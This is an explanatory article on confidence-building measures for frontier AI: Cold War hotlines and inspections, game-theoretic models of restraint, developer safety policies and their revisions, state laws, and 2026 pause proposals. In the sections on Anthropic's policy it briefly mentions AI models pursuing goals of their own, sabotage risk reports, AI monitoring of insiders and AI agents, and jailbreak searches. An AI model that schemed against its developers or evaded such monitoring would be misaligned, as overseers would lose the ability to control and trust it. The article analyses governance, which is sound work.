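# Confidence-building measures for frontier AI: pre-commitment, trusted access and verification between states and developers

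## What confidence-building measures are and when a promise is believable

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, by which a government or company makes others less uncertain about its capabilities, intentions or conduct without giving up any of its power. The term comes from Cold War diplomacy, where it covered hotlines between capitals, advance notice of military exercises and invitations to foreign observers. In recent years researchers and diplomats have applied it to artificial intelligence, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that train these models (developers) and the governments that oversee or buy them may promise to test a model before release or keep hackers from getting it, but most people who depend on such promises cannot check them.

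Ioana Puscas's 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the standard definition of these measures from disarmament work: "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension", and to make countries trust one another more. Arms control, by contrast, limits what a party may have, such as a number of missiles, and usually comes with a treaty. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) uses this distinction to classify the AI dialogue and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 as confidence-building measures. Neither restrains innovation or shifts the balance of AI power, and neither comes with enforcement or verification.

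The distinction is less clear in practice. Puscas also counts some "constraint" measures as confidence-building, such as caps on the number of large exercises in a year. These measures restrict an army's conduct without reducing its weapons.

Governments use confidence-building measures, although they are a weaker tool, because they are easier to agree on. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that such measures require little trust at the outset and, in the United States, no vote in Congress. A state can also revoke them to protest a rival's behaviour, which is convenient for that state but less so for anyone relying on its promise.

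### The Cold War models

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed Washington and Moscow that they badly needed a quick way to talk. On June 20, 1963, they signed a memorandum establishing a direct link, a telegraph cable with a radio circuit as a backup. Each government agreed to keep its own end working continuously and to get messages promptly to its leader. The best-known use, described in *Hot Line Agreements* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), came during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the United States explained the movements of its Mediterranean fleet over the line so that Moscow would not misread them. The hotline let each side explain its actions when it mattered, but gave the other side no way to check the explanation. Although the hotline did not limit any weapons, President Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and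 disarmament".

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, and aircraft made threatening passes. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks, required ships doing surveillance to keep a safe distance, and required ships manoeuvring close to one another to use accepted international signals. Each navy also promised, as a rule, three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, and the two met every year to review what had happened. A captain could now tell a routine manoeuvre from a hostile one, because both sides had agreed what routine looked like. According to FAS, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. His remark is evidence about conduct rather than goodwill, but it is one official's account and cannot separate the effect of the rules from everything else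 that changed in those years.

Land exercises posed a harder problem, since an army gathering for manoeuvres looks much like an army gathering to attack. In 1975 the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) agreed in the *Helsinki Final Act* to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The notice had to give the purpose, the size and type of the forces, the area and the expected dates. A large force moving without notice therefore became a warning sign. But the Soviet Union had to announce only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders. Observers came only by invitation, and the host decided how many came and on what terms.

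Eleven years later the same states closed most of those gaps at Stockholm. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986) gives the new terms:

- 42 days' notice of activities with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, anywhere in Europe as far as the Urals;
- mandatory invitations to observers above 17,000 troops;
- yearly forecasts, with a ban on activities of more than 40,000 troops that a state had not announced a year ahead (two years ahead for more than 75,000);
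- inspection from the air or the ground, with no right of refusal.

The conference spent its first eighteen months arguing over whether to settle for declarations, as the Soviet side wanted, or require inspection as well. A serious result looked possible only when Moscow indicated in late summer 1986 that it would accept inspectors. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Europe Security Pact Approved*, reported that the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. The Stockholm agreement let states check for activities that another government had not announced, which they could not do under Helsinki.

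Some confidence-building measures have stayed in use after relations between the states involved worsened. Shoker and colleagues note that after Russia invaded Ukraine, its military kept sending the United States information about missile launches through a data exchange that dates from the Cold War.

### Two attempts to carry the idea over to AI

In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss which of these measures might suit AI. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list six in the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, and are fairly candid about the weaknesses of each.

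- Crisis hotlines. A line is no use if nobody answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin.
- Incident sharing, on the pattern of aviation, where reports of accidents and near misses make the next one less likely. Participants could not settle which model behaviours count as an incident, or what would move a company to report its own.
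- Model cards, system cards and transparency reports, in which a developer describes what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found. Outsiders have trouble verifying them, partly because they often describe the base model, while the public gets a version with further safety training.
- Content provenance and watermarks, which identify AI-made text and images. People can strip them out; saving an image as a compressed JPEG file is sometimes enough.
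- Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises. Red teamers attack a model on purpose to learn what harm it could do, and in a table-top exercise officials talk their way through an imagined crisis. Where trust is low, even a simulation is hard to organise.
- Sharing of datasets and evaluations, for instance collections of dangerous requests that every model ought to refuse. US arms-export rules cover some of the science that such collections would contain.

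In May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from every regional group at the UN to score options from ten families of measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. The most acceptable, at 3.7, was a public commitment to write a national AI strategy, which requires almost nothing of a government and scored 3.3 for impact. Agreement on areas of unacceptable risk, possibly in politically binding documents, scored 3.6 for impact and 3.2 for acceptability. A new UN expert group on the subject scored lowest on both, at 2.5 and 2.7. Puscas warns that the scores only illustrate the views of the participating states. They still fit an old pattern in which governments prefer measures that commit them to less.

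Puscas also draws a warning from the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members are supposed to file yearly forms about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence research. Many don't file them. Others file forms with errors, sometimes because they rushed or because two ministries failed to communicate. Even an innocent mistake can raise the suspicion that the forms are meant to reduce.

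### Why private developers complicate the tool

In all the Cold War cases, states made promises to each other about ships and troops they commanded. Most frontier AI, however, is developed by private companies. A government that wants to reassure a rival about a model first has to find out what the model can do, and Shoker and colleagues report a concern raised at the workshop that policymakers may not know what exists within their own borders. The government then has to get the company to act as promised, by law, contract or persuasion.

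An AI company makes promises to its own government, to customers, and to competitors who would use anything it discloses. Its secrets are commercial as well as military. It can also adopt confidence-building measures without any government. Something similar happened in space, where states spent years stuck between transparency and secrecy, and commercial operators with satellites to protect began to write their own best practices, in effect "unofficial" confidence-building measures.

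The technology makes intentions even harder to judge. An observer can infer something about intentions from a tank division on a border, but very little from a model in a data centre, because the same model can summarise documents, find flaws in software or help to select targets. Fortunately, as the workshop participants noted, research on making models safe is partly separate from research on making them more capable. Companies can therefore share tests and safety methods without revealing how to build a stronger model.

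Governments also test frontier models themselves, through bodies called AI security institutes. The two most relevant here are American and British. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was originally the UK AI Safety Institute. When Shoker and colleagues compared them in early 2024, the British institute had £100 million and the American one had a suggested budget of $10 million. Such institutes let a government assess a model without relying entirely on the developer's word. The assessment is partial, because testers learn only how the model responds to the prompts they have time to try. Neither government set up its institute to reassure a foreign rival.

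### When restraint pays

Whether anyone should rely on a promise depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. Suppose two rival companies or governments can each either race or restrain themselves, for example by holding back a dangerous model. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Different numbers would change the thresholds but not the two kinds of case.

| What happens | Your payoff, assurance case | Your payoff, temptation case |
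|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You race, the rival restrains | 3 | 5 |
| You restrain, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance case, each side does best when both hold back, so neither wants to cheat, and the only danger is holding back alone. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3.

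Suppose each side thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back. Holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and end up with 2, though both would prefer to hold back together and get 4. If each instead thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to hold back, with the same payoffs, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes careful AI development as a collective action problem of this kind, in which even well-meaning companies cannot adopt better practices on their own without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, expects distrust between companies and between armies to have the same result, with people cutting more corners on safety because they fear that others will take advantage of them.

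In the temptation case, racing alone is worth 5. The expected value of racing is then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every possible value of *p*. Even a party certain that its rival will hold back gets 5 by cheating and 4 by keeping its word. No amount of trust makes restraint the better choice, and trust may even make matters worse, since cheating yields the most against a trusting rival.

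The risk of getting caught can help. Let *d* be the probability that others detect a party racing alone and *F* the penalty it then suffers. Cheating yields an expected 5 − *dF*, so it stops being attractive once *dF* is at least 1. A penalty of 4 therefore deters cheating if the chance of detection is at least 25 per cent, while a penalty of 2 requires at least 50 per cent. A penalty of one half would not deter cheating even if detection were certain.

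That threshold assumes each player is certain the other will hold back. With any doubt, the expected penalty has to be larger, at least 2/*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. If *p* is 90 per cent, that is about 1.2. At an expected penalty of 2, the payoff from racing alone is 3 and the players are back in the assurance case, where each still needs to think the other more than two-thirds likely to hold back. So players still need trust when racing can be detected, but without detection even complete trust would not make holding back the better choice.

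The sum also depends on the penalty arriving in time. If racing alone gives one party a lead so large that nobody can punish it, *F* is close to zero whatever the inspectors find. To guard against this, Brundage says outsiders should be able to believe, among other things, that if a developer's plans turned harmful, visible signs would appear early enough for others to act.

Frontier AI probably fits both cases, depending on the subject. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Lonergan quotes, illustrates the temptation case. But Washington and Beijing also both fear AI systems in decisions about nuclear weapons, where neither has much to gain from the other's accident. A measure that is adequate for nuclear decisions may be worthless for the competition to lead in AI.

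Hotlines, regular dialogue, notice of planned activity, system cards and shared tests mostly raise *p*, because they let a well-meaning party show what it is doing. Inspections, outside testing, audits and tracking of the specialised chips behind large models raise *d*. Brundage proposes rewarding whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose a secret data centre or a laboratory that shows its auditors the wrong model, which would also raise *d*. These measures don't supply the penalty, which has to come from a law, a contract, lost customers or a rival who stops holding back.

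### Signals that a bluffer would not send

Words alone barely change *p*, because a party that means to cheat will say the same words. The usual solution in international relations is a costly signal, an act that shows intent because an actor without that intent would find it too costly. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains. A party can sink costs, by spending something upfront that it cannot get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to incur a cost only if it breaks its word. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied the idea to AI in 2023. It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, and licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs. It also added installment costs, which a party continues to incur over time, and reducible costs,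 which it incurs at the start and can later earn back.

Suppose a rival cannot tell whether it faces a sincere party, with the assurance payoffs above, or a bluffer, with the temptation payoffs. If the rival believes the promise and holds back, the sincere party gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2, while the bluffer gets 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3. The bluffer would therefore pay any flat fee that the sincere party would pay to be believed, so paying one does not show sincerity. A penalty that applies only if a party later races works much better. The sincere party never incurs it, and once the expected penalty is above 1, the bluffer is also better off keeping the promise. Sunk costs can still distinguish the two if the spending itself makes racing harder, as when a company gives safety work the chips it would have needed to train its next model.

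However, even honest parties usually have to give something up to reassure others. To show that a model is harmless, a developer may have to reveal how it works, who uses it or how it is guarded, and Brundage treats this conflict between evidence and secrecy as the basic difficulty. Suggested ways around it include neutral auditors who confirm a claim without publishing what they saw, laws that require every company to disclose the same things so that none is disadvantaged by disclosing first, and exchanges that start small and grow as each side reciprocates. Brundage takes some hope from nuclear weapons, where rivals eventually admitted each other's inspectors to weapon facilities. Volkswagen is a counterexample, since it deceived regulators about emissions from cars, a far narrower technology than AI.

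### Three mechanisms and four tests

Most of what governments and developers have tried with frontier AI uses one or more of three mechanisms. Pre-commitment is a promise made in advance to act in a stated way, designed so that breaking it harms whoever made it or is visible to others. The safety policies that AI companies publish are examples. Pre-commitment is a form of tying one's hands, and it affects *p* and, if the author has staked something on the promise, *F*. Trusted access means giving only vetted users, evaluators or governments access to a restricted model, under conditions. The developer gives up some sales, and a few outsiders can see the model for themselves, though the developer often chooses who they are. Verification is any process by which one party gains evidence that another's claim is true or its promise kept, and it affects *d*.

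In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space suggested that states should ask, for every measure, who carries it out and who will be able to confirm that they did. Four questions cover most of what there is to ask about a promise on AI.

1. Is the promise specific? "More than 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead" leaves little room for argument. The formula that AI "must be kept under human control", which appears in the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, leaves a great deal, because the two governments could disagree for years about whether either had broken it.

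2. Is a breach visible, and to whom? Helsinki's observers came if the host invited them, and Stockholm's inspectors came whether the host liked it or not. Between those two lies most of the difference between a claim and a check. The Biological Weapons Convention forms show a subtler failure, in which other states can see that a form is missing or odd but cannot tell laziness from concealment.

3. Is a breach costly? A voluntary promise can carry a price. Puscas finds that states reacted sternly when others abruptly dropped practices they had kept up for decades. A new promise has no such history behind it, so its author has to put up something else, such as a contract, a legal duty or a reputation that customers care about.

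4. Who can change the terms? The 35 states at Stockholm adopted their thresholds by consensus, and no army could rewrite the document on its own when 13,000 troops became inconvenient. A company that writes its own safety policy can usually revise it alone. Some freedom to revise is necessary: critics of the biological forms complain that science risks overtaking them, and AI moves faster than biology. But if a party can lower a threshold just before it crosses it, it never has to break its promise at all.

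## Company safety policies that promise action at set thresholds

Frontier developers' most detailed promises are their safety policies, in which a company publishes what it will do once its models reach certain levels of capability. These policies consist largely of if-then commitments. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the company will hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Karnofsky (2024) explained the reasoning in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Part of the idea's appeal was that people could accept it without agreeing on how soon dangerous AI would arrive. People who expected it soon would get early safeguards, and anyone who thought it would never come would be agreeing to little more than some testing.

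### The parts of an if-then commitment

Anyone writing such a commitment has to settle what capability triggers it, how to test for that capability, what safeguard it then requires, what happens if the safeguard isn't ready, and who decides. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

The trigger is an AI model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. Karnofsky assumes this person has a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months available. How much damage counts as catastrophic remains open.

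Nobody can directly test how much a model would help novices carry out an attack, because the ideal experiment would have them build and release real weapons, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, but this would be slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert act as a future model over chat, see where novices get stuck, and ask a real model about those steps. In 2024, most testers took the simpler approach of quizzing the model on chemistry and biology.

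A model that fails an easy test presumably couldn't help someone make a weapon, but a pass only means the developer can't use that test to rule out the danger. Even a failure isn't conclusive, because better prompting, further training or extra tools may bring out abilities that the testers missed. Some policies therefore include a buffer, requiring safeguards when a model seems to be getting close to the threshold.

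In Karnofsky's example, the developer must then put two safeguards in place. It may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined person from extracting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone with the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't do both should neither release nor keep the model, which in practice means pausing development at the first warning signs.

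The weakest part of these policies is who makes the decisions. The companies that had policies in 2024 decided for themselves, though they made some provision for telling their boards and intended to bring in outside auditors. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises "to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities" and thought the approach would eventually need qualified auditors and regulation.

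### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them and describe how it would keep risks below them. Each also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

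These terms were more specific than companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, but they let each company choose its own thresholds and assess whether its own model stayed below them. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the terms, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They agreed to share what they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. That clause is a small promise of trusted access within a pre-commitment, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept it.

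Publication is the easier part of the promise to check. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published policy, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Some of those ten published late, and the other six still had not published almost a year after the deadline.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level required stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing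 catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023. It publishes every version and, for most of them, a marked-up comparison with the previous version, so anyone can see what happened to particular promises.

| Promise | What Anthropic did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Lengthened the interval to six months in 2024, after finishing one round three days late | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them |
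| Strengthen safeguards once a model can copy itself and survive unaided | Turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further testing in 2024 | The ability, at the level first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards |
| Define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it in practice | Dropped the promise in March 2025 | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
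| Protect ASL-3 models from theft, including by most insiders | Excluded all sophisticated insiders in May 2025 | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by customers was the likelier danger |
| Keep ASL-3 protections on models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons | Kept it, and promised in 2026 to maintain or improve them | The risk continues |
| Hold back a model without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Replaced the promise in February 2026 | One company's restraint cannot make the whole industry safe |
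| Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Reduced this to at least 200 employees in July 2026 | The company was growing and some material was highly sensitive |

Some of these changes are routine corrections. The first version required Anthropic to show that its models were below a threshold by a sixfold margin in effective computing power. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were never designed to measure that margin. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. A company that volunteers its own small breaches is more believable than one that reports none, although only Anthropic was in a position to find these.

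The change on insiders looks worse because of its timing. It took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic thus narrowed the security standard just before having to meet it. The explanation isn't unreasonable, since an outsider who tricks a public model into giving weapons advice is a different threat from an engineer who steals the weights. But the same argument would have applied a year earlier, when no release depended on it.

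Another difficulty was judging whether a model had crossed the threshold for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's policy at the time required it, once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, to identify how the model might pursue goals of its own and explain how it had addressed those risks. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had earlier promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that this safeguard would not depend on an uncertain test of whether the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 the same day.

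Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if its capabilities were well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger safeguards are mostly in the industry list, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

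The rewrite added two duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, explaining why it considers their risks justified. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls "not hard commitments" but on which it publicly grades itself. One goal, due on January 1, 2027, was to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model past its safeguards) than all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal on October 6, 2026, with an automated system. Anthropic itself compared the system with nearly five months of outside findings on its biological-weapons filters and judged the result.

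### What a careless rival changes

Karnofsky foresaw that companies that kept their promises might lose ground to companies that made none. The suggested remedy was an escape clause that would let a developer stop complying if someone outside the arrangement was close to building a more capable model. All three leading developers have since added something similar to their policies, but the terms differ considerably.

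The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

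Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept more discretion over its response. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply. The February 2025 version recommended a level of security for each capability. But Google DeepMind said these recommendations were for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

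Anthropic turned the clause around. Instead of listing conditions for relaxing a duty to delay, it lists the conditions under which the duty exists. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
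- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for a situation in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that situation, it does not commit to a delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" one.

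Conditional promises suit the assurance case, in which a company benefits from holding back only if its rivals are likely to do the same. But the condition is reliable only if the evidence about rivals is, and each company has to gather that evidence from outside while having a commercial reason to find its rivals' safeguards poor. One careless developer near the frontier could also be enough to loosen OpenAI's requirements and lift Anthropic's duty to delay, so these policies may weaken together when they matter most.

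### A threshold met by expectation

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On November 10, its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed that the company had met its threshold for automated AI research.

A company meets that threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines this acceleration as twice the normal rate, or two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, models gain ninefold, so a year at double the rate must bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without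 much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the speed-up, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic had trouble writing this definition. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it excluded the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. Its August risk report estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

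*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage in the filing. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it reported having met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build, not on anything it had seen its current models do. On November 9 it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

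The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling. That wording makes sense. By the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished, and a company that waited for proof would put its safeguards in place too late. Declaring the threshold met early was the cautious choice, and Anthropic deserves credit for making it when it could have kept waiting for the data.

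An expectation is much harder for others to check, though. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and some of its forecasts remain confidential. Investors can sue over material misstatements in a registration statement, so this disclosure carries more weight than a blog post. That liability encourages a company to warn people about a risk but does not force it to reduce the risk.

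Under the policy, Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on defending its systems against the best-equipped attackers in the world;
- keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI;
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings;
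- make its internal search for jailbreaks better than the combined efforts of its paid outside participants;
- publish its progress in Risk Reports, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to stop or slow down. It had launched the security projects by April and met its jailbreak goal in October, so it had done part of what the list required before the declaration. Under its far more demanding recommendations to the industry for the same threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a training delay at the end of November, but the delay was among the chief executive's "voluntary and unilateral actions" and did not follow from the threshold.

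The declaration may not have set off every duty linked to the threshold. The policy requires a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The duties to delay also apply only if Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its expected rate of progress, just after judging that its newest model fell short of it. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic's (2026) policy page, updated on December 2, still listed the July version as current, so the company had not rewritten the threshold's definition in the weeks after the declaration.

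### Can a promise bind the company that wrote it?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He predicted more generally in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026) that a leading developer would change a threshold if its model technically crossed it but seemed harmless.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity defended the company by pointing out that it had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. They conceded that it had been easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". That concession matters because a pre-commitment works through what other people believe about it. Employees, customers and rivals who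 took the policy as binding were misled by its tone, even if they could have found the warning in the text.

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, took a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. Both points seem right. An unconditional promise to stop that nobody believes does little to raise *p*, the probability rivals assign to a company holding back. A modest promise kept in public might do more, but it requires less of the company when the danger is greatest.

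The better reply to the objection is that publication leaves a record. Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy, as critics did within days of the rewrite. At least 200 employees see each unredacted Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether the results were safe. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, which gives its advice some force. These measures make policy changes visible and slightly harder to make,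 but they don't let anyone outside Anthropic stop one.

Three sets of rules now add legal consequences to these policies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are complying. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

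California enforces whatever framework a company has published, until the company publishes another one, but does not set the thresholds or decide which safeguards are enough. The framework may also be a different document from the safety policy that people have read. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", so it could drop a promise from the policy without changing the text that California enforces.

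Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It largely follows California's law and is due to apply from January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's agreement with lawmakers removed that ban.

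The European Union goes furthest. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign, and following the code is one accepted way to show that they do. Signatories promise to decide in advance what level of risk they would accept and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must also send their safety framework, and any update to it, to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies still define acceptable risk themselves, but an EU regulator can reject their definition.

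## Offers by AI companies to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said publicly that AI development should slow down. A company can act on that view in three ways, and a rival should interpret each differently. It can pause on its own and accept the loss whatever others do. It can offer to slow down if its competitors do the same, which means giving up nothing until they accept. Or it can ask for a law that binds every company, including itself, and leave the decision to a legislature.

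On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way of pausing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its offer was conditional, as Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier" in several countries to agree (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

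### The July letter

On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the research. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). SmarterX's list of signatories includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

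The signatories wanted help building the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI took the same position in a company statement, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to help prepare for that (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

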